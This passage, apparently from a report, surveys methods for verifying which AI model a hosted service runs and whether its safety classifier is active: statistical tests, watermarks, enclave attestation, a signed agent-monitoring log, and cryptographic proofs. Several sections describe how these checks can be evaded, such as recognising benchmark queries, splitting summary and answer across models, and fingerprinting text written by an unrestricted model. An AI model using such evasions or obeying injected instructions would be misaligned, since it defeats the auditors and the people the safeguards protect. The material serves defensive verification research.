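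The probabilities also varied with the chip and the software, even in a controlled experiment, especially for the first few tokens. The tester also needs the model's weights and a service that returns the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while Anthropic's and Amazon Bedrock's returned none. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method worked reliably against a determined provider, and suggested secure hardware as a remedy.

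### Looking for individual answers that don't fit

Later tests score each answer separately. In Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, the tester sends each prompt to the service once and generates many answers to it on a local copy of the model. The tester scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be, then ranks the service's answer among the local ones. If the models are the same, these ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. A clear departure suggests a different model.

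Because the method needs only one answer per prompt, the tester can use prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The method had more statistical power than MMD in every case that Zhu and colleagues tried, including two that bear directly on safety: a hidden system prompt that encouraged jailbreaks, and a model that had received further training. But they assumed that the tester knew the service's settings, which even honest companies often don't publish.

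*API-TAIL* (2026), an October paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for those unknown settings. It uses the model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer's surprise is high if it contains many words to which the named model gives a low probability. The tester first finds the temperature at which the z scores add up to roughly zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. This adjustment removes much of the effect of legitimate differences in settings, which tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. The tester then counts the answers with a z score above 3. The service fails if the count is above a threshold, which is set so that honest simulated services fail at most 5% of the time, whichever of 16 to 19 sets of settings they use.

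This count is less vulnerable to mixing because it grows in proportion to *s* rather than *s*². If a service takes 10% of 200 answers from another model, about 20 answers could stand out, even if the other 180 look normal.

The researchers tested services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, their test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. In the short-answer trials, adapted versions of MMD and the rank test never detected 10% substitution once the researchers had set the thresholds to tolerate the same honest variation.

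In one combination, the new test never caught the substitute at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform under ordinary settings. At the same rate, the test caught that release from another provider 69% of the time with 200 requests. The false-alarm figures also exclude ten endpoints that used heavily compressed weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. The researchers made the mixtures themselves, so the results don't show how often commercial services substitute models.

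### A watermark in the reasoning summary

Many reasoning models show users a short summary of how they reached an answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a hidden statistical mark in these summaries. Their method, SUMMARK, can't work through queries alone, because the provider has to help set it up.

An independent auditor uses a secret key to choose a different set of tokens for each model, covering about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on for each model that makes the model use its set more often in summaries. The provider switches on the add-on for the model it says it is serving. To check a published summary, the auditor counts how many of its tokens come from the named model's set and flags the summary if there are too few. This check requires only the summary, the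 model's name and the key.

The main experiments covered four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SUMMARK detected an average of 97.5% of substitutions on general questions, 99.9% on mathematics and 100% on programming. The auditor tests each summary separately, so mixing doesn't dilute the evidence. But if substitutions were rare, many flags would be false alarms, as with the linear probes for deception.

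Performance fell in harder conditions. With 6 to 12 models enrolled, average detection in mathematics was 75% to 82%. SUMMARK caught only 11% of mathematics summaries from an 8-bit copy of the smallest model. Rewriting the summaries through another language reduced average detection across the main mathematics tests to 79%. When the researchers trained other models to imitate marked summaries, up to 63% of the imitations passed. The results may not apply to the most advanced commercial models, which are much larger than any of these.

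A more basic limit is that SUMMARK checks the summary, not the answer customers rely on. A provider could use one model for the summary and another for the answer, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule this out. Checks that use a model's internal activations can be tied more closely to the answer, but they also need the provider's help.

### Resold access to commercial models

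An outsider can't download the weights of GPT-5 or Gemini, but can check companies that resell access to these models by comparing their services with the official one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested three of the resellers on eight models each, using a program that sends prepared questions and compares the answers with those of known models.

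Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, answers sold as GPT-5 looked most like those of GLM-4 9B, a small open model. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These four don't look like cost-cutting, and some may be errors by the program or undisclosed upgrades. On endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves, the program missed 5% of substitutions, compared with 18.67% for model equality testing, and wrongly flagged 3% of services that ran the advertised model.

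All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not determine the cause. The resellers might have changed the settings or cut off the model's reasoning, or the match might have been wrong. A customer who had checked only the model's identity would have missed the difference in quality.

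Resold models scored lower for harmfulness than the official versions in some tests and higher in others. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. Under another, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official model. A weaker model may score lower because it fails to decode a disguised request, rather than because it has better safeguards. Researchers who measured a safety technique through one of these resellers could have published a result that was true of some other model or configuration.

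### Why safeguards are harder to test

The hospital group has nothing to compare B's service with, because B develops and serves its own model and the group has neither the model's weights nor a copy of B's whole production system with the classifier known to be on. Gao and colleagues suggest using a service's own earlier answers as the reference. That could show that B's product had changed since March, but not that the classifier was already missing then.

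Even with a perfect reference, the hospital group would learn almost nothing about the classifier from ordinary questions. If the classifier blocks one ordinary answer in 10,000, removing it changes a share s = 0.0001 of the answers. The squared discrepancy is then one hundred-millionth of what it would be if every answer changed in the same way. The group would have to send requests whose answers the classifier is likely to block.

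If those requests are dangerous, B's model will refuse most of them before the classifier has anything to block. Suppose the group sends 1,000 dangerous requests and gets 10 dangerous answers. B's model might have refused 990 requests with no classifier running. Or it might have refused 800 and written 200 dangerous answers, of which the classifier blocked 190. In both cases, the group would see that 99% of its requests failed to get a dangerous answer. An auditor with even the lowest level of access in Brundage and colleagues' scheme could tell which had happened by having B switch the classifier off.

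A tester can see some clues from outside. If an answer stops halfway and a standard notice replaces it, an output filter is a likely cause, although the notice wouldn't show whose filter it was. A tester could also repeat a fixed set of harmless biology questions every week, including some that the product wrongly refuses. A sudden fall in refusals might mean that B had raised the classifier's threshold, but it might also mean that B had retrained the model to refuse less, so it would be better treated as a reason to ask B what changed than as proof that B broke a promise.

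The service may also treat test queries differently from other users' queries. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and use the proper model only for those. Ordinary-looking prompts reduce this risk in tests that identify a model, but they help much less in tests of a biology filter, because requests for help with a dangerous virus are never ordinary traffic. Even an honest service may treat the tester differently. B might restrict an account after several dangerous requests, so that later refusals reflect the account's history. It might also have given a biosecurity researcher's account looser filters than the hospital's.

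A could partly solve this by training its classifier to block an agreed harmless phrase. Antivirus companies do something similar with a standard test file, which lets customers check that their software is on without handling a real virus. The hospital group could ask B's product to repeat the phrase everywhere it uses the product. An answer containing the phrase would be strong evidence that the classifier wasn't blocking answers there. A blocked answer would be weaker evidence that the classifier was running, since a simple word filter could also block the phrase.

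## Attestation by secure hardware

Remote attestation gives the hospital group evidence about the software behind B's product, while the test phrase would show only how the product behaves. A chip in B's server signs a statement of what software the machine has loaded, and the hospital's own computer checks the statement before it sends a question.

### How the hospital's computer checks a server

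The method depends on a trusted execution environment, or enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares it to "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Early versions could isolate only a single program with little memory. Newer ones can isolate a whole virtual machine, and some Nvidia chips extend the protection to graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models.

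Suppose the hospital's computer is about to open a session with B's product.

1. Measurement. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software that it loads. A typical design keeps the result in a register that programs can add to but cannot overwrite. If the register holds r and the next file has hash h, the new value is r′ = H(r ‖ h), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. A change to any file, or to the order of loading, changes the final value.
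2. Key generation. Software inside the enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave.
3. Signature. The hospital's computer sends a random number. The chip signs the measurement, the public key and the random number, using a secret key that nobody should be able to extract from it. The random number stops B from reusing an old statement.
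4. Comparison. The hospital's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It then compares the measurement with a published reference value for the software that the hospital is willing to trust.
5. Encrypted session. If the values match, the hospital's computer uses the public key to set up an encrypted channel. Only the enclave can read the question, and the answer comes back through the same channel.

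Putting the public key in the signed statement prevents B from cheating by producing attestations on one properly configured server and answering the questions on another. This works because the second server can't decrypt a question encrypted for the first.

A matching measurement shows only that the server loaded the software behind the published value, and that software could still forward the question outside the enclave. For the match to reassure the hospital, a competent reviewer must have examined the source code, built the software from it and obtained the same value.

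### What the measurement has to cover

The measurement has to cover B's model, A's classifier file, the threshold, the setting that controls whether the classifier blocks answers or only records scores, the list of exempt accounts, and the code that routes requests. Measuring the model alone would provide no information about the classifier.

Some of these files are too large to include in the software that the hardware measures at startup. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the model's weights arrive after the enclave is running. The measured software must then hash each file as it arrives and include the hash in a signed statement. Otherwise, the attestation would cover the program that loads the classifier but not the classifier itself.

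Settings cause a different problem because they change often. If the threshold is part of the measured software, an engineer who raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 also changes the measurement, and the hospital's computer will refuse to connect. This catches a change that a hash of the classifier file would miss. But if B adjusts its settings every day, somebody has to review a new reference value every day.

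*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) addresses this problem in gateways, which forward requests to one of several AI providers. An attestation of the gateway's program does not show which route a given request took, because the available providers, backups and prices change more often than the program does. In the paper's design, the customer sends a set of rules with each request, the gateway's operator signs its own policy, and the enclave permits only what both allow. For example, a customer could require a particular provider and accept a second one only if the first times out. The enclave then signs a record of every attempt, including failed ones.

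In a controlled test with one request at a time, this added less than half a millisecond to nearly all requests. A prototype on Amazon's enclaves completed 30 live requests, but each had only one permitted route, so the live trial did not test the rules for switching providers. A reseller could use such a record to show that it had contacted the official service, but not which model answered, because the provider remains outside the enclave.

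B could use a similar arrangement. The measured program would stay the same for months, and the hospital's rules would require version 2 of the classifier and a threshold no higher than 0.5.

The attested software must also control every channel through which an answer can leave the server. It should hold each answer until the classifier has scored it, then encrypt it for the user. The model must have no network connection of its own, and the software must not release unscored answers when the classifier is slow. A reviewer can check these properties in the code. If the classifier runs on a separate machine, that machine needs its own attestation, which the main server must verify before accepting the classifier's scores.

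B may reasonably want to keep the threshold secret from attackers. It could add a long random number to the settings file, publish a hash of the file, and show the file itself only to an auditor. The random number is needed because a hash of the threshold alone would not hide it. An attacker could hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

### Linking an audit to a customer's session

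The same technique can connect a test result to the model that a customer later uses. Schnabl and colleagues designed a three-stage system in which an auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions, and a developer supplies the model. The developer never receives the questions or gives the auditor the model's weights.

1. Preparation, which is optional. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave. The enclave makes a smaller, quantized copy and signs a statement that links the hashes of the two models.
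2. Audit. The developer and the auditor each verify a new enclave before sending it their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. It publishes a signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
3. Use. Another enclave retrieves the audit statement from a public log. The developer loads its model, and the enclave shuts down if the hash is wrong. Customers verify the enclave and receive a signed statement with each answer, which covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

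A customer who received a harmful answer could give this last statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. The system would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

In the paper's text, the audit signature covers the result, but the pseudocode omits the result from the data to be signed. An enclave that followed the pseudocode would let someone publish a false result with a genuine signature, so this needs correcting before anyone builds the system.

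Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use CPUs instead of GPUs. It ran a four-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of the benchmarks MMLU (general knowledge), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat (toxic answers). The table compares the prototype with two of their baselines.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU with a 16-bit model, no enclave |
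|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors without one and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but by its own figures that is the ratio between ordinary processors without an enclave and the GPU. An audit that produced 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost $11.60 in the enclave, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. That is affordable for an occasional audit, but customers would probably go elsewhere if they had to wait nearly two minutes for a short answer. Most of the cost comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five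 times.

The preparation stage allows a developer to audit the small copy and deploy the full model, on the grounds that the copy is a good approximation. Better chips would reduce this weakness but might not remove it. The signed statement proves that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In the prototype, the small model gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 and the larger one gave 13. With samples that small, the true rates could differ by about two percentage points, which is nearly as large as the rates.

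### Proof that a guard ran before an action

When an agent can send emails or run programs, a safeguard has to act before the agent does. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls (requests to other programs, such as an email service) inside an enclave and keeps a signed record of the checks. They designed it for the regulatory sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires, where developers test systems under supervision before release.

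Suppose a user asks an agent to collect some product reviews and email them to a colleague. Before the agent reads any reviews, a planning model writes down the tool calls that the task should need. The system then applies four guards:

- Plan. Each call must match the next one in the plan exactly, including the tool and its inputs.
- Operating system. Tools may use only the files, network connections and other resources that the plan requires.
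- Law. A language model judges whether a disclosure of personal data complies with European privacy law or American health privacy law.
- Stopping. The system halts the agent when it reaches a time or resource limit, or when the user interrupts it.

If one of the reviews contains a hidden instruction to email a stranger, the agent may try to obey it. The monitor will block the call because it doesn't match the plan.

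The monitor adds every call and verdict to a chain of hashes:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the hash of entry i, seqᵢ is the entry's sequence number and cᵢ₋₁ is the chain's previous value. Deleting, altering or reordering an entry changes the final value. A hardware-backed signature covers that value for the whole run, so a regulator can recompute the chain and compare the result with the signed value.

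Duddu and colleagues tested three open models as agents, using 150 cases for the legal guard and up to 400 for each of the others. The tools were simulated and returned placeholder responses. The guards for the plan, system resources and stopping made no errors, roughly as one would expect from software that compares actions with fixed rules.

The legal guard was less reliable. It blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the agents, while allowing 96% and 90% of their lawful ones. With the third, which ran on Gemma-3-12B, it blocked 81.8% of unlawful disclosures and allowed 92.5% of lawful ones.

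A further test of 100 cases covered actions that the operating system should forbid. The monitor alone prevented only 74% of them, because it cannot observe what a tool does internally. Filters in the operating system stopped the rest. The hardware's signature covers the policy from which the software should have created those filters, but it does not directly show that the software installed them. Duddu and colleagues leave the missing measurement for future work.

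They still write that regulators could confirm that the operating system had enforced a ban on network access, but the signature doesn't establish this. They give the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the system could prevent. In that case, OpenAI mistakenly believed that its test environment was isolated, so a record of the intended isolation would have been little help.

All four guards together added at most 0.42% to the running time. This excludes the overhead of running the models in an enclave, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7%, citing earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks are probably a better guide than Schnabl and colleagues' fivefold estimate, which was a forecast by a team whose prototype had no GPU.

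Strict enforcement of the plan also blocks an agent that changes its plan for a good reason. Requiring an exact match works better for tasks whose inputs are known in advance than for tasks in which the text of an email depends on what the agent has just read. Duddu and colleagues accept this in a sandbox, where a high share of blocked actions is useful information for the regulator, but it would annoy B's customers.

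B could use the chain without the strict plan. Each entry would record an answer's hash, the classifier's version, the score and what the software did next. The auditor in the earlier example had to rely on logs written by B's own software. With an enclave, B might still write the software, but the auditor could check that reviewers had examined the version producing the logs.

### Apple's public log of server software

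Apple already runs a service on these principles, Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple built it to keep users' data private even from its own staff. In the design described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, maintenance staff have no special interface for bypassing the privacy protections, even during a serious outage, and can't gain more access by loading extra software onto a running server.

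Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer, quotes Apple's explanation that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. In a passage that someone copied to the German technology site ComputerBase, Apple explains that the device enforces this with encryption, making the key to its request available only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log.

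Willison was particularly impressed by how the design handles changes to the code. If Apple changes the software, the measurement changes, and devices won't use the new version until it is in the log. This makes it hard for Apple to show researchers one version and run another. Apple could still log a flawed version, and users might depend on it before any researcher noticed the flaw.

On 24 October 2024, Apple announced the release of a security guide for Private Cloud Compute, along with the software and some of its source code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading each release, and running it on a Mac with demonstration models. Outsiders can therefore examine the software as well as its hash. B could match this only by letting auditors inspect the parts of its software that it keeps secret.

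*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, praises the design's use of secure hardware but warns that the guarantees to users are limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple makes the server, writes its software and makes the phone that checks it. B would probably buy its chips from another company, so an attestation from B's servers could be more independent in this respect than one from Apple's.

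### Trials with AI developers

Enclaves have also let outsiders test a model without either side revealing its secrets. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, ran a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied an open model as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied a set of biology questions called CAMEL-bio. The test ran in an enclave on Nvidia H100 chips in the cloud.

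The trial used an open model, so it put no secret weights at risk. It could show that the software worked, but not that a developer would trust the software with a commercial model.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later trial in which two organisations used unreleased prompts to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud. The organisations were AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, and Singapore's AI safety institute. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

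With this arrangement, an auditor could test A's classifier on dangerous questions without giving A a chance to train on them, and A would not have to hand over the classifier. However, a confidential test alone does not show that customers get the model that the developer loaded for the test. Showing that requires something like the last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' design, with attestation of the servers that customers use.

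### What cloud companies and model services offered in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while they are in use. Fifteen rely on technology that was already in commercial use. Attested inference in an enclave is in the next category, "near-term", meaning the main components exist and companies could integrate them in roughly two to three years. A certificate for each answer, showing the model, the prompt and the enclave that produced it, needs more research and might take five to ten years.

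Much of this judgement depends on what four large model services documented. The table is based on their documentation as of 22 May 2026, when Ansari saved it.

| Company | Secure hardware that customers could rent | Attested inference through its model service |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Confidential virtual machines and an attestation service | Not offered for Gemini or partner models on Vertex AI |
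| Amazon | Nitro Enclaves | Not offered on Bedrock |
| Anthropic | None listed | Not documented |
| OpenAI | None listed | Not documented |

A hospital with good engineers could therefore have rented an enclave, loaded an open model and a filter, and attested the whole system itself, but it could not have obtained an attestation for Claude or ChatGPT through the services in the table.

Ansari attributes the gap to companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. Apple's service supports this view, since Apple, which was not among the four companies surveyed, had already attested its AI servers to ordinary users' devices. But it may be a little optimistic for the largest models, which need many GPUs at once. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for several GPUs in one enclave as a limitation.

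The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. The usual measure of agreement was 0.74 with one weighting method and 0.53 unweighted, but Ansari warns against relying heavily on either figure because the sample is so small.

Ansari also rated each method against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles. One role is the deployer, the organisation that runs the model for users. Ansari rated 17 of the 20 methods inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The other three, attested inference, signed tool calls and rate limits, offered only partial protection.

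A state can run models on its own servers, where commercial platforms' controls don't apply. It might also compromise the keys or services that make attestations trustworthy. These possibilities are a serious obstacle to verification between states. They also affect the highest assurance levels, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible.

The ratings for weaker adversaries are harder to interpret. Ansari rates attested inference as adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against one of low capability. A method that is adequate against a stronger adversary should normally be adequate against a weaker one. The low-capability rating may therefore need revising, but the finding about states does not depend on it.

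### Weak classifiers, other servers and the chip maker

An attestation can accurately describe a classifier that works badly. When Duddu and colleagues' legal guard judged the Gemma agent's disclosures, it missed about 18% of the unlawful ones. The signed record would correctly show that the guard had examined and approved each of them. In B's case, hardware could at best make three of the five links certain: installation, coverage and continued operation. If the other two links each have a 90% chance of holding, the announcement has an 81% chance of holding, up from 59%. Raising it further would take better evidence that the classifier stops dangerous answers, including those from B's model.

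It is hard to be certain even that every server runs the classifier. The hospital's computer can refuse to use a server without a valid attestation, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon has no reason to do the same. Apple's approach works well for privacy because the check protects the person whose device performs it. A biology classifier protects people who never use the product, and they need to know that B runs no other servers without the classifier. Attestations from the servers that do run it can't show that.

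B can solve part of this problem for copies it supplies to customers' own data centres. It can encrypt the weights and release the key only to an enclave whose measurement includes the classifier. The customer then can't run B's model without the classifier unless it defeats the hardware's protections. But B trained the model and could keep an unencrypted copy, so this method proves nothing about B's own machines. An auditor would still have to check the signed answers and attested servers against B's billing and chip records, and might miss a few hidden servers.

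Anyone who relies on an attestation also has to trust the company whose key signs it. If a manufacturer lost control of its signing keys, or a government compelled it to cooperate, someone could forge a valid statement. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in enclave designs. Because the measurement includes the firmware, a verifier can reject machines that run a flawed version, but only after someone has discovered the flaw. Someone with physical access to a server may also be able to defeat its protections.

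Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step on hardware from several vendors. Suppose two vendors' products each have a 2% chance of a serious undiscovered flaw, and the flaws are independent. If a verifier requires attestations from both, forgery is possible only if both products are flawed, which has a 0.04% chance. But a flaw in either product could leak the weights or the test questions, and the chance that at least one is flawed is about 4%. A regulator might accept this tradeoff, but a developer worried about theft might not. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they require far more computation.

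## Cryptographic proofs and repeated computation

The hospital group can check developer B's product without trusting the chips in B's servers. It could ask B for a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, or have someone with a copy of the model repeat the computation and compare the results. A proof can keep B's weights secret. Repeating the computation takes much less computing power than producing a proof, but whoever does it needs the weights.

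### Committing to a model

Either way, the hospital needs to know which model it is checking. B can identify the model by publishing a hash of its weights, h = H(W). The hash acts as a commitment, because B can't switch to other weights without changing the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it.

A zero-knowledge proof can prove a statement such as "I know weights W for which H(W) = h, and the model with those weights gives answer y to input x." Anyone who has h, x and y can check the proof without seeing W.

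South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to connect a benchmark score to the answers that customers later receive:

1. The developer converts its model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic steps that the proof must cover. Software turns the circuit into a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
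2. The developer runs the benchmark in the ordinary way and records the inputs and outputs.
3. The developer produces a proof for each output. Every proof contains H(W).
4. Outsiders check that the proofs are valid, that the hash is always the same, and that the outputs add up to the published score.
5. When a customer receives an answer, the developer proves that it came from weights with the same hash.

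If the developer publishes every output, outsiders can look for problems that don't show in the overall score, such as a face-recognition model that works badly for some groups. But competitors can also use the outputs to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead keep the outputs private and publish one further proof that the overall score is correct, but outsiders then can't check the outputs for problems.

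South and colleagues suggest that the developer could "predict, then prove", sending customers the answer immediately and the proof minutes later. A customer could also ask for a proof of a single suspicious answer, which takes much less computation than proving all of them but establishes nothing about the others.

### How a short proof can cover a long computation

An old method for checking matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, shows why checking can take less work than computing. Suppose a server claims that AB = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about n³ steps. A verifier can instead choose a random list of numbers, r, and check whether:

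A(Br) = Cr

A verifier can check a claimed matrix product C = AB by picking a random vector r and testing whether A(Br) equals Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² steps. When n = 10,000, that is 300 million steps instead of the trillion needed to redo the multiplication in the standard way. A wrong C will almost certainly fail if the verifier draws the entries of r from a large enough range. Proof systems for language models extend this idea to a whole model, and the zero-knowledge ones also hide the matrices.

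Other operations fit less easily into a proof. The prover can handle them with a table of allowed inputs and outputs, but a table covering every 24-bit input would need almost 17 million rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting such inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits, which could replace the 24-bit table with two 12-bit tables of 4,096 rows each.

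### Proving times since 2024

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) extended these proofs to large language models. The table compares its system with South and colleagues' system.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 15 kB |
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 0.7 MB |
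| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Under 200 kB |

The nanoGPT proof covers one generated token, so proving a 100-token answer would take 77 hours unless the developer proved several tokens at once. It also needed a 219 GB proving key. South and colleagues found that the memory needed for such keys limited model size more than anything else.

Later papers made zkLLM look much slower than it seems to be. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check, multiplying 986 and 803 seconds by the number of tokens. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the 986 seconds are for making the commitment and the 803 seconds are for proving. A developer has to commit to its weights only once. The 803 seconds also appear to cover about 2,048 tokens rather than just one,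 because *Sable* (2026), a paper on a newer system, converts them to 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. If so, proving a finished 2,000-token answer would take about 13 minutes.

Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, or about 0.02 seconds per token. That is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, but Sable's graphics chip has 3.5 times as many cores and a higher clock speed, so the method itself is probably closer to 10 or 15 times faster. Sable is also not zero-knowledge, so it would not suit a developer that must keep its weights secret. The same paper reports that FlashProve, which is zero-knowledge, takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token on a larger model.

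Proving time varies a lot with the set-up. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. It also reports that rerunning zkLLM's public code on a somewhat different chip took about 25.5 minutes, nearly twice the original time. DeepProve's developers report 64 tokens a minute, but *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for DeepProve to prove the smallest GPT-2 model with 16 tokens of context. Short contexts make the time per token look high, since going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the total time by only about 1.8.

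Some of the newest figures come from very small test problems. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is aimed at commercial services, reports checking a proof in 10.1 milliseconds, but the proof was for a reference circuit with only 64 rows. Proofs can also be large. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which certifies the outcome of training, reports proofs of 17 to 20 MiB, about 100 times the size of zkLLM's.

### Opening part of the computation

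A cheaper approach is to have the server commit to all its intermediate results and then reveal a few that the verifier chooses. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do this with individual neurons. A neuron's activation depends on the activations that feed into it:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. A verifier who knows the right weights can check this equation for any neuron the server reveals.

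Checking neurons at random didn't work well, because differences between models usually appeared only in the later layers. Anchuri and colleagues therefore start from a random output and follow a random path back to the input, checking one neuron in each layer. The server can't alter the input, so a false answer must create an inconsistency somewhere between the input and the output.

This reduces the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The method is meant to detect a model that behaves substantially differently from the named one. Several attempts to forge a convincing record failed, but Anchuri and colleagues only conjecture that forgery is hard in general. If B trained the named model a little further to refuse less, the result might be too similar to the original for the method to detect. The server also reveals some of its internal values,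 so the method doesn't keep the model fully secret.

### Why two honest runs differ

A verifier with the weights can run the model again, but the results may not match even if the server ran the same model. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 and 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

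A graphics chip may add numbers in a different order depending on its design, its software and how many other requests it is handling. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but even a tiny one can change a word in the model's answer, and every later word depends on that one. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different answers.

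An ordinary hash doesn't work here because the smallest difference changes it completely. The verifier needs a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the computation changes slightly, and a rule for how much change to accept.

### TOPLOC's fingerprints

In TOPLOC, the server saves a fingerprint of the model's final hidden layer after every 32 tokens. The fingerprint records the 128 largest activations, which are less affected by rounding than small ones. The server stores them in 258 bytes as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points.

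To check an answer, the verifier feeds the whole text through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time. The verifier then compares the two sets of values.

Computers store such numbers in a form like 3.14 × 10², but in base 2, with leading digits called the mantissa and a power called the exponent. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it compares the mantissas and rejects the answer if their average difference exceeds 10 units or the median difference exceeds 8.

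| Comparison | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different chips or software | At most 28 |
| Same model with an added system prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed substitutions in their main tests. However, they chose the limits after looking at the errors from honest runs, which makes the absence of false alarms weaker evidence. They also say that the method may not reliably detect 8-bit arithmetic and that small changes from further training are much harder to catch.

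A dishonest server can evade TOPLOC in a more serious way. It can write the answer with a cheaper or less restricted model, run the named model over the finished text, and submit the resulting fingerprint. The fingerprint will be correct because it shows only how the named model processes the text, not which model wrote it. This extra step takes fairly little computation for the same reason that the verifier's check does.

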